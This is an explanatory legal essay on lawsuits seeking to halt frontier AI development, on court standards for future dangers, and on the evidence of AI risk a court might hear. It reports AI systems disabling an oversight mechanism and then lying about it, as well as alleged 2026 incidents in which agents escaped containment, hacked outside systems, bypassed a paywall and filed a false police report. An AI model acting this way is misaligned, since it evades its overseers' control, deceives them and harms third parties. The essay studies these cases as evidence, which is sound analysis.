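The actual suits against AI developers are American, and none relies on horizontal effect. The broadest is *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund lists the other plaintiffs as the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are seven legal entities belonging to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

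California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The word "unlawful" makes the statute unusually flexible, because a plaintiff can borrow almost any other law: if a practice breaches that law, a judge can order the business to stop. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

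- using AI to build more capable AI, known as recursive self-improvement
- trying to create AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that may slip out of the company's control

The hacking claim looks the most conventional, because breaking into computers is already illegal and the plaintiffs can point to past incidents. But computer crime statutes usually require someone to have acted knowingly, and the developers will say that nobody told the systems to break in. The first two practices have much less basis in existing law, since no California statute forbids building a very intelligent machine.

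To cover that gap, the plaintiffs argue that the developers are creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community. The traditional examples are a blocked road and a stinking factory. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on both past incidents and potential future harm.

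American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a Californian appeal court upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses, because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was poisonous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers and refused to extend public nuisance to the making and selling of lawful products. The AI plaintiffs are in California, the more favourable state, but they want the judge to stop products that do not exist yet, whereas the lead paint was already on the walls.

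The plaintiffs also say that they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the defendants' models, according to ABC News. The suit may depend on this claim, because since 2004 private plaintiffs have been able to use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023, California's supreme court held that an organisation meets this test if it spends staff time responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, provided that the time was not spent preparing the lawsuit. So the four groups do not have to show that AI endangers them more than anyone else, only something like a budget in which money moved from one programme to another. This test is far easier to meet than the one the four Swiss women failed in Strasbourg. The developers will presumably reply that some of these groups exist to warn people about AI, so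 nothing was diverted.

The freeze the plaintiffs want covers only new models, so existing ones would apparently stay on the market. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages or penalties under this statute, so a court order is almost the only remedy they can win. Bot Mutiny found no response from any defendant and no ruling as of November 13, the day after the filing. When the developers respond, they will probably ask the judge to abstain. California courts can refuse to hear an unfair competition claim that would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy, and whether to halt an industry seems to be a clear example.

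### Florida, eight other states and Hawaii

Florida's case is narrower and further along. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, including deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits, an injunction and a ruling that Altman is personally liable.

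OpenAI's first recorded defence concerned the choice of court. The company moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law because the state had cited a federal statute on children's online privacy. Florida replied that all of its claims arose under Florida law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). The dispute took up most of the summer and did not address whether ChatGPT is dangerous.

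Two weeks later, on September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The same motion would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, restrict the collection of young children's data, and stop the company from misrepresenting how safe the product is. The state's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal.

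OpenAI replied publicly that it was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", and that it had paused training its most capable models until more safeguards were in place. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, described it as a recent announcement on the day Florida filed its motion. The pause may even weaken the motion, because a judge is less likely to forbid something that the defendant has stopped doing. Shell's progress on its own target defeated part of Milieudefensie's claim for the same reason. Florida can answer that OpenAI paused voluntarily and could resume whenever it chooses, and American courts are generally sceptical of defendants who stop only when someone sues them.

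On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Each state filed separately in its own courts, so the rulings could differ. The states mainly allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and misled them about its safety, while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds that some of the states' demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and other protections for young users. By mid-October, the press had reported no formal defence or ruling.

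The demand about self-improving models fits oddly with the rest. If a judge finds that ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous advice, the natural remedy is to change ChatGPT or how OpenAI describes it. An order about how the company may build future models would need a separate justification, and a judge who sympathised with the states could easily grant the other demands and refuse this one. Florida's request has the same weakness, although the state did cite incidents in which OpenAI's systems acted without permission.

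Tamlyn Hunt's suit in Hawaii came before all of these, after he had spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to regulate AI. He writes in Scientific American that he was not asking for a permanent ban. He demanded safety measures, including that OpenAI restore its old commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on alignment and safety research. When he wrote, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the case and the court had not yet ruled.

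Hunt, a Hawaii resident representing himself, had the weakest legal position of the group. But the order he requested may have been the best designed, because it took its measurable requirement from the defendant's own public commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research. A judge could check whether the company met that commitment without deciding how safe an AI model ought to be. However, a public commitment is not usually a contract with the public, and a company can normally change its research budget. It would probably also be hard to show that spending the 20 percent would make anyone in Hawaii safer.

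### Why they pleaded consumer and nuisance law

A plaintiff who wants to sue OpenAI in an American court starts with ordinary law, mainly because American constitutional rights bind almost nobody but the government. California is a partial exception. Its supreme court held in 1994 that people can enforce the state constitution's right to privacy against private organisations. That would help someone whose data a developer had misused, but not someone who feared being killed.

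Ordinary law has advantages too. A state attorney general can enforce consumer law without having been harmed. Several of the claims concern injuries that have already happened, so a judge can hold the defendant responsible without deciding whether AI might end the world. If a case survives the first motions, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. This might matter more than the final order, because the companies hold so much of the relevant evidence.

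Consumer law also offers states the prospect of large settlements. The states had recently succeeded against Meta with similar arguments about children's safety, and Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, connects the October suits to Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion. An attorney general who has just seen consumer law produce a settlement of that size has little reason to try a right-to-life claim. However, only eight states sued OpenAI, while 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

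But consumer law mostly concerns what a company sells and what it tells its customers, and a developer could cause a catastrophe with a model that it used only internally and never sold or made claims about. Deception is also hard to allege against companies whose chief executives keep warning that their technology could destroy civilisation. Plaintiffs can use those warnings to prove that the companies knew of the danger, but the same warnings make it harder to argue that the companies hid it. Florida avoids this problem by focusing on claims that ChatGPT is safe for ordinary users, which is sensible but takes the case further from catastrophic AI risk.

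In theory, nuisance law covers internal development. But the interference must be unreasonable, and American judges commonly weigh the harm against the usefulness of the defendant's activity. Developers would cite medical research, jobs and competition with China. Judges can also weigh competing interests in a rights case, since governments can plead other public interests, but a judge who starts from the right to life will probably give less weight to a company's commercial reasons.

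A victory under ordinary law would also be easier to undo than one based on a federal constitutional right. If the San Francisco plaintiffs won, the developers could ask California's legislature to amend the Unfair Competition Law to exclude AI development, or ask Congress to override state law with a federal statute. After *Neubauer*, by contrast, the German parliament had to change the climate law because the constitution required it.

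The developers also face legal pressure not to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google were sued for allegedly making an illegal agreement to slow AI development, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. A developer that privately wanted to slow down, but only if its competitors did the same, might therefore find a court order useful. An order binding all five companies would give each a reason to stop without an agreement between them. Florida's order would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could carry on.

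## How certain a future danger must be

Someone who sues a state or a developer over a feared AI catastrophe is asking a judge to act on something that has never happened. Courts have several tests for future dangers, some much stricter than others. The tests also apply to different questions, such as whether a claimant gets a hearing at all, whether a government has neglected its duty, or whether a company must pay for flood defences. The most lenient wording a lawyer can quote may therefore come from a different kind of case.

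### Serious, specific and imminent

The strictest test comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997). In 1990 the operator of the Mühleberg nuclear power station near Bern applied to extend its licence indefinitely and raise output by 10 percent. Ten people who lived within four or five kilometres objected that the plant had serious, irreparable construction defects, and attached expert opinions. The Swiss government dismissed their objection along with some 28,000 others and extended the licence to the end of 2002. No Swiss court could review that decision, so the ten complained that Switzerland had denied them access to a court, which Article 6 of the Convention guarantees.

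The judges held by twelve votes to eight that Article 6 did not apply. The neighbours had not shown that the plant exposed each of them to a danger that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent". Without such a danger, the judges thought, the benefit of any extra safety measure was also hypothetical.

This reasoning is close to circular, because the neighbours had to prove the danger before they could have a court examine it. Judge Pettiti, writing for seven of the eight dissenters, asked whether people had to be irradiated before they could sue. He quoted the neighbours' point that the authorities had given out iodine tablets in the villages closest to the plant, which suggested somebody in government considered an accident possible.

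In *Athanassoglou* (2000), residents near another Swiss nuclear plant submitted their own expert report and lost for the same reason. According to a summary on the legal database Lexploria, the judges saw no material difference from the Mühleberg case. They added that people could not use Article 6 to contest nuclear power itself, or to transfer the final decision on each plant from the government to the courts. A defendant would cite that passage against a claimant who wanted to stop all frontier AI development.

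In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights relaxed its imminence test for climate change. People may go to court over harm that is not strictly imminent if it is "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)" unless somebody acts. This does not help with an improbable danger, and most experts who warn of extinction from AI do not call it highly probable, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge.

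### Real and immediate risk

A different test, from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), applies when a court decides whether a state has failed to protect someone's life. A London schoolteacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The judges said a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers. The family lost because they could not show that the police should have recognised such a risk at any stage.

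The requirement that a risk be "real" is fairly undemanding. In *Rabone* (2012), a hospital had let a suicidal patient go home for a weekend. Expert evidence put the risk of suicide at about 5 percent on the first day, rising to 20 percent by the third. The UK Supreme Court thought this was plainly a real risk rather than a remote or fanciful one.

Courts have also read "immediate" flexibly. In *Öneryildiz*, the experts reported on the Istanbul rubbish tip two years before it exploded, and the European Court of Human Rights still found that the authorities had known of a real and immediate risk. The Dutch Supreme Court went further in *Urgenda*, reading "immediate" to mean that a danger directly threatens the people concerned, even if it will only materialise in the long term. The European Court was more cautious in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, where it required a serious, genuine and sufficiently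 ascertainable threat to life, with some closeness in time between the threat and the harm. A claimant worried about AI would therefore prefer the Dutch reading, but she would still have to prove that the risk was real.

### Uncertain effects of a known hazard

The European Court of Human Rights was more generous to the applicants in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, the 2025 case about decades of toxic waste dumping in a part of Campania where about 2.9 million people live. Researchers had found raised cancer rates there but could not trace a particular person's illness to a particular dump. The court did not require the residents to prove such a link. Because the authorities had long known of the general risk, scientific uncertainty about its effect on each applicant did not excuse them from acting, and their duty included investigating the risk.

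The last point may be the most useful to an AI claimant, since it prevents a government from relying on ignorance it has done nothing to correct. But the uncertainty in Campania was about who had fallen ill and why, and nobody disputed that burning hazardous waste releases poisons.

The UN Human Rights Committee uses looser wording. Its General Comment 36 (2018), a non-binding guide to the right to life, refers to "reasonably foreseeable" threats and does not require the threat to be immediate or the victim to be identifiable. The committee also thinks nobody should develop autonomous weapons or put them into operation until their use is shown to be compatible with the right to life, which puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. This passage covers only weapons, but a claimant could cite it as evidence that the committee is willing to demand proof of safety in advance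 for at least one use of AI.

The committee was stricter when it had to decide an actual case. In *Billy v. Australia*, it concluded that the Torres Strait islanders had not shown a "real and reasonably foreseeable risk" of physical endangerment. Three dissenting members objected that the majority had borrowed this wording from a case about a man whom New Zealand had deported to Kiribati, and that a stricter test made more sense in that case. The committee's test may therefore be little easier to meet than the one in *Osman* when the danger is ten or fifteen years away.

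Precaution is the most lenient standard. In *Tătar v. Romania*, a father and son lived about 100 metres from a gold-processing works in Baia Mare that used cyanide. In January 2000 a dam at the works broke and released roughly 100,000 cubic metres of contaminated water. They blamed the son's asthma on the cyanide, but the judges found that they had not proved this. The judges still held that Romania had violated Article 8, because residents faced a serious health risk and the authorities had neither assessed it properly nor told people about it. They cited the precautionary principle.

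Under a precautionary standard of proof, a claimant can win without showing that the harm will probably happen, but she has to show a serious possibility of harm that the state has not properly examined. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, even though the EU's own scientific committee had not found an immediate risk. The court said that the authorities could act before anyone had proved the danger, but not on the basis of a "purely hypothetical" risk.

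The Romanian and Italian judgments would therefore only partly help an AI claimant, because the dam had already broken in one case and people could see and smell the burning waste in the other. Two German cases are closer to hers, since the claimants feared disasters that had not happened.

### The collider complaint

In 2008 a German woman living in Zurich tried to stop CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from running its Large Hadron Collider at full energy. She feared that the collisions would create tiny black holes, which might grow and destroy the Earth in less than five years. CERN has immunity from national courts, so she sued Germany, one of its twenty member states. She wanted the government to press for limiting the collider to the energy of older accelerators, at least until somebody had disproved the danger empirically.

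Two administrative courts refused her an interim order, and in February 2010 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, declined to hear her constitutional complaint. The judges nevertheless set out a standard surprisingly favourable to people who worry about catastrophes, although the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) makes the outcome sound like a joke.

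They said that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, current scientific and technical knowledge must practically rule out that outcome. If scientists discuss a comprehensible way such a disaster might happen, or if experts cannot completely rule one out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state takes part in the dangerous activity, it must stop. Any risk beyond such reasonable doubts is residual risk, which all citizens have to accept as part of living in a technological society.

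The woman lost because she had not described a danger of that kind. The judges required her to explain coherently how the experiment would lead to the disaster, to address attempts to refute her, and to argue at a professional level. Some of her supporting ideas, including an "atto-quasar", were not backed by any scientific publication, and she acknowledged that nobody had worked them out even in outline. The few scientists who supported her said only that no one had disproved their models.

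Most physicists, by contrast, argued that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harming the planet, and if tiny black holes could destroy celestial bodies, white dwarfs and neutron stars would not exist.

The judges considered it the government's job to consult the available knowledge and weigh the risk, and the courts' job to check that it had done so responsibly, so they did not decide the physics themselves. Courts in North Rhine-Westphalia later ruled the same way, and Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that they relied on CERN's safety reports from 2003 and 2008. A German court would probably defer to the government in an AI case too, but only if the government had assessed the risk.

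The court also distinguished the complaint from its own 1970s decisions on nuclear power. Nobody in those cases doubted that radioactivity kills, and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it. The collider complaint concerned a danger that, according to the government, did not exist. AI falls between the two. Its dangers are more contested than those of radiation, but many more experts take them seriously than the handful who feared the collider.

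### One percent over thirty years

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, co-owns a house in Huaraz, about 25 kilometres from a glacial lake called Palcacocha. In 1941 the lake broke through its natural dam, and the flood killed several thousand people. Lliuya believed global warming had made another flood likely. He wanted the energy company RWE to pay a share of the cost of flood protection equal to its share of global emissions, which he finally put at 0.38 percent.

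The Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), a regional appeal court, accepted the principle of such liability but dismissed the claim because it did not think the lake seriously threatened his house. The court assessed the threat by how likely the harm was and how soon it might happen, and said that a claimant can show a lower probability if the interest at stake is more important. It looked only thirty years ahead because nobody could make a serious prediction about the lake beyond that.

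Lliuya had pointed out that German authorities plan for floods that occur once in a hundred years, but the judges refused to apply that standard to a dispute between private parties. A public authority guards against danger in general, whereas an owner who wants to make a company pay must show a concrete threat to his own property.

Two court-appointed engineers modelled the lake, the valley and the town. They concluded that water would reach the house only if falling ice raised a wave at least 20 metres high, which they expected about once in 3,000 years. The probability of at least one such wave in thirty years is 1 − (1 − 1/3,000)^30, or about 1 percent. Lliuya's experts wanted the court to count events that happen once in 300 years. By the same formula, the probability of at least one such event in thirty years is 9.5 percent.

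The judges said that 1 percent was not enough, even if doubled or quadrupled to allow for further warming, but they did not say what percentage would have been. They also counted it against Lliuya that the water would probably be no more than about 20 centimetres deep at the building and would not damage its structure. The ruling therefore does not establish that a 1 percent chance of mass death would be too small.

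Lliuya also relied on a 1988 judgment about a lemonade bottle that exploded and partly blinded someone in one eye. Germany's highest civil court had considered the manufacturer's liability even though the risk was below 0.1 percent. The judges in Hamm replied that a manufacturer repeats a small risk with every bottle, so the risk adds up over time, while Lliuya's case concerned a single relationship between two parties. An AI claimant could use this distinction, because a developer runs the same model in millions of conversations and tasks, and a tiny chance of disaster in each could add up to a large one. Her difficulty would be that the bottle industry already knew about the risk from earlier explosions.

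The legal scholars Paul Grimm and Jan-Erik Schirmer argue in *Success Without Victory* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the 1 percent figure is doubtful because the engineers left out large rockfalls and projected past events into a warmer future without adjustment. The judges had considered both objections. The engineers had found no trace of a large rockfall into the lake in the previous 83 years, and nobody had the long-term temperature measurements that would show whether the frozen ground above the lake was thawing. The engineers had planned to drill for that information, but the authorities did not give permission and drilling cost too much.

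Lliuya had to prove the threat, so the missing data counted against him. This should worry an AI claimant more than the 1 percent. She would have even less data about how often the feared event occurs, and in a private-law claim a court could find that she had not proved her case because of that gap.

### Whether a larger harm should lower the threshold

Both German courts accepted that a claimant can show a lower probability of harm when more is at stake. The basic argument is that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and no government would knowingly license a factory that was going to kill 8,000 people. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a similar test in 1947, under which a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Extinction also differs from other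 harms because nobody would be left to claim compensation or learn from the mistake. If a court waits until the danger is imminent, it may be too late for any order to help.

Very low estimates also call for caution because the calculations behind them may be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the collider. If physicists put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that they have made a mistake is much higher than that, and if they have, their figure is no guide to the danger.

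The obvious objection is that this arithmetic could rule out any experiment. Anyone can imagine a way for an experiment to end the world, nobody can show that the probability is exactly zero, and a large enough loss will outweigh every benefit of the research. The Bundesverfassungsgericht made this point when it refused to accept chains of events that nobody could check independently, since opponents could then stop any research project by writing a suitable warning. A developer could use the same arithmetic to argue that a delay might deprive humanity of the one invention that would have saved it from a pandemic. A judge who accepted bare possibilities would have no basis for preferring one story to the other.

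The German court examined the quality of the warning before the size of the harm. A claimant must describe a coherent mechanism that fits what the field knows, and support it with arguments that qualified people could take seriously. The size of the harm helps her only after she has done this, but it then matters a great deal, and the state may have to act on a probability that would be far too low in an ordinary case. This is probably the best available position, because a judge can dismiss the atto-quasar claim without calculating the probability of human extinction.

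This test would be harder to apply to AI than to particle physics. The judges demanded expert argument particularly in sciences with highly developed theories, where established laws rule out most far-fetched scenarios. AI research has no comparable laws that show whether a more capable system will escape human control. A claimant would therefore rarely contradict established theory, but she could not rely on it to prove her case.

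Judges would also have to decide which experts to trust. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the developers and may own shares in them. Judges would therefore have reason to discount their reassurances and give more weight to their warnings, which go against their financial interest.

The defendant would also matter, because the same evidence could be enough against the German government but not against the developer. Under the constitutional standard from the collider case, a mechanism of harm that serious scientists discuss can be enough to oblige the government to take precautions, although the claimant would still have to show that the government had done nothing or that its measures were plainly inadequate. To sue the developer under the property law that Lliuya used, she would have to prove a concrete threat to herself within a period that a court could assess.

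## What evidence of AI danger a court would hear

A claimant could try to prove that present AI systems cause harm, that future systems could escape human control, or that human extinction is likely enough for a court to act on. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third. A judge would have to test each claim separately, although lawyers will be tempted to combine them, for example by using a real computer break-in to introduce an argument about extinction.

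### What the IPCC gave climate claimants

The IPCC assesses published studies rather than conducting its own research. Member governments approve the summary line by line and accept the much longer chapters behind it without negotiating every sentence. The scientists who write the assessments use fixed terms for probability, with "very likely" meaning at least 90 percent and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent. A judge can therefore adopt a finding and its stated probability without having to choose between experts.

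The judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen* remarked that neither Switzerland nor the intervening governments disputed the IPCC's findings. States also agreed before the ICJ that the IPCC's reports are the best available science. Even Montana, which has no seat on the IPCC, barely contested the science when a lawsuit by young residents came to trial in 2023. It had lined up Judith Curry, a climate scientist known for her scepticism, but decided not to call her.

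### Two international assessments of AI

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the nearest equivalent for AI. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), assesses evidence published before December 2025. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning. Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, each nominated an adviser, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. The advisers gave only technical feedback, the writers had full discretion over the text, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

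The second body is a UN scientific panel that the General Assembly created in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. They published their first findings in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The findings represent a broad consensus among the members, and again no government approved them. The panel is not allowed to cover military uses of AI or recommend policies, so it will not tell a judge what a careful government should do. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

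Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They conclude that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, that experts disagree greatly about the likelihood, and that the evidence cannot show whether today's capabilities would grow into such a risk. A defendant would cite all three conclusions. The UN panel warns more bluntly that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gives no probability. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is a weaker claim than that it probably will.

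Both documents are much more useful for showing how a disaster might happen, which the German collider complaint did not coherently explain. Bengio and colleagues explain that a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. They also describe how a system might acquire the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. In another experiment, a model told to reach its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done.

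A defendant could object that a claimant who cites both assessments is citing much the same source twice. Bengio leads one group and co-leads the other, and the UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several important points, including that assurance of safety largely depends on the developers' goodwill. The objection is fair, though the earlier group's contributors also included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists well known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe.

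The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is the closest thing to a finding that governments have themselves approved. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration is a political statement and gives no probability or timeframe, but signatories would find it hard to dismiss the danger as science fiction. This would be especially hard for Britain, because one of its ministers wrote a foreword to the 2026 assessment and its AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat.

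### Surveys of experts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Other respondents were asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, and gave a median of 10 percent. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave the outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

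A defendant's lawyer could challenge the survey's 5 percent figure in cross-examination. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted took part. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent refers to people dying. And people who are good at building AI models may be no better than anyone else at predicting how those models will affect the world.

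The Forecasting Research Institute tried to deal with the last problem. In 2022 it brought together AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, and had them argue for months. The median specialist still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. But neither group had foreseen how fast AI would improve. Several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. On average, the specialists had given only an 8.6 percent chance of an AI doing so by that year, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

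The institute also found that the public's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was about 5 percent. When it asked for odds and gave examples of unlikely events for comparison, the median was about one in 15 million. These surveys are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they don't reliably measure how large it is.

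### Personal estimates and company admissions

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). He also considers current models low-risk. A lawyer could not directly compare his estimate with Dario Amodei's 25 percent, which also covers outcomes well short of extinction and has no deadline.

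Neither man has published a calculation that another expert could check. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such estimates in general in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Insurers can estimate fire risk from past fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but AI researchers have no past AI-caused extinctions to count and no theory for calculating the probability of one. A witness who gave a court an estimate of 10 percent would therefore have trouble explaining why it was not 1 percent or 40 percent.

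Older remarks by executives are weaker evidence still. The complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quotes Sam Altman in 2015, before he ran OpenAI, predicting that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Elon Musk comparing AI development to summoning a demon. People exaggerate on stage, and an executive may benefit from making his product sound powerful. A technical paper from Google DeepMind, also quoted in the complaint, is better evidence. It treats AI at or above the human level as plausible by 2030 and mentions harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

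Formal company documents deserve more weight, because several people have usually checked them. According to the complaint, Anthropic told American regulators in November 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. Securities lawyers tend to list every conceivable danger, since shareholders can sue over the ones a company leaves out. The filing is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But it supports the argument that money could not repair the damage afterwards, which plaintiffs commonly have to show before a court will forbid something in advance.

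Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more careful. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies in a model that its developer did not intend, is low. It also considers severe, unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, however, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm. It also concedes that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models get larger. A claimant would quote these concessions, and the defence would insist that the judge also read Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk is low.

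### METR's reviews

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, has more access than most outsiders. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Later that year, METR examined Anthropic's own claims.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

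Both sides in a lawsuit would want to call these reviewers as witnesses. The defence could point out that an outside body agreed the risk was low. The claimant could answer that this assurance depends on the models staying weak, while developers are spending enormous sums to make them stronger. The review is limited as evidence because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing.

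METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its second review, was published on November 5 and covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had far more access than for its first review, but the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. An American court could order Anthropic to give that material to a claimant's lawyers under a confidentiality order, but a claimant in Strasbourg would be much less likely to see it.

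### The break-ins of 2026

The most concrete evidence comes from incidents in which AI agents broke into other people's systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs allege that in July 2026 hundreds of agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI found out days later. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The newsletter mentions only one agent, so a claimant would also have to prove how many were involved.

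The complaint lists further cases. An OpenAI agent got unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and others tried to break into a university's digital library in New Mexico. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false report about an unsolved murder, and another bypassed a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. The plaintiffs add that developers were eventually investigating thousands of possible incidents, not confirmed attacks.

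So far these allegations rest on newspaper articles, which American courts do not normally accept as proof that the events they report happened. The plaintiffs would need system logs and testimony from engineers, which would also show what the developers had asked the agents to do. An agent that breaks out of a hacking exercise and keeps hacking is evidence of poor containment. The case for misalignment would be much stronger if the agent had been doing ordinary office work and hacked somebody on its own initiative.

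The complaint also uses "loss of control" more loosely than scientists do. OpenAI apparently regained control of its agents, whereas in the severe scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report*, nobody can regain control without unacceptable sacrifices. Still, a company that needs days to notice a break-in by its own software has shown that its monitoring can fail. The report's reassuring conclusion about current systems also predates the incidents, since its evidence stops in December 2025.

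### The evidence on the other side

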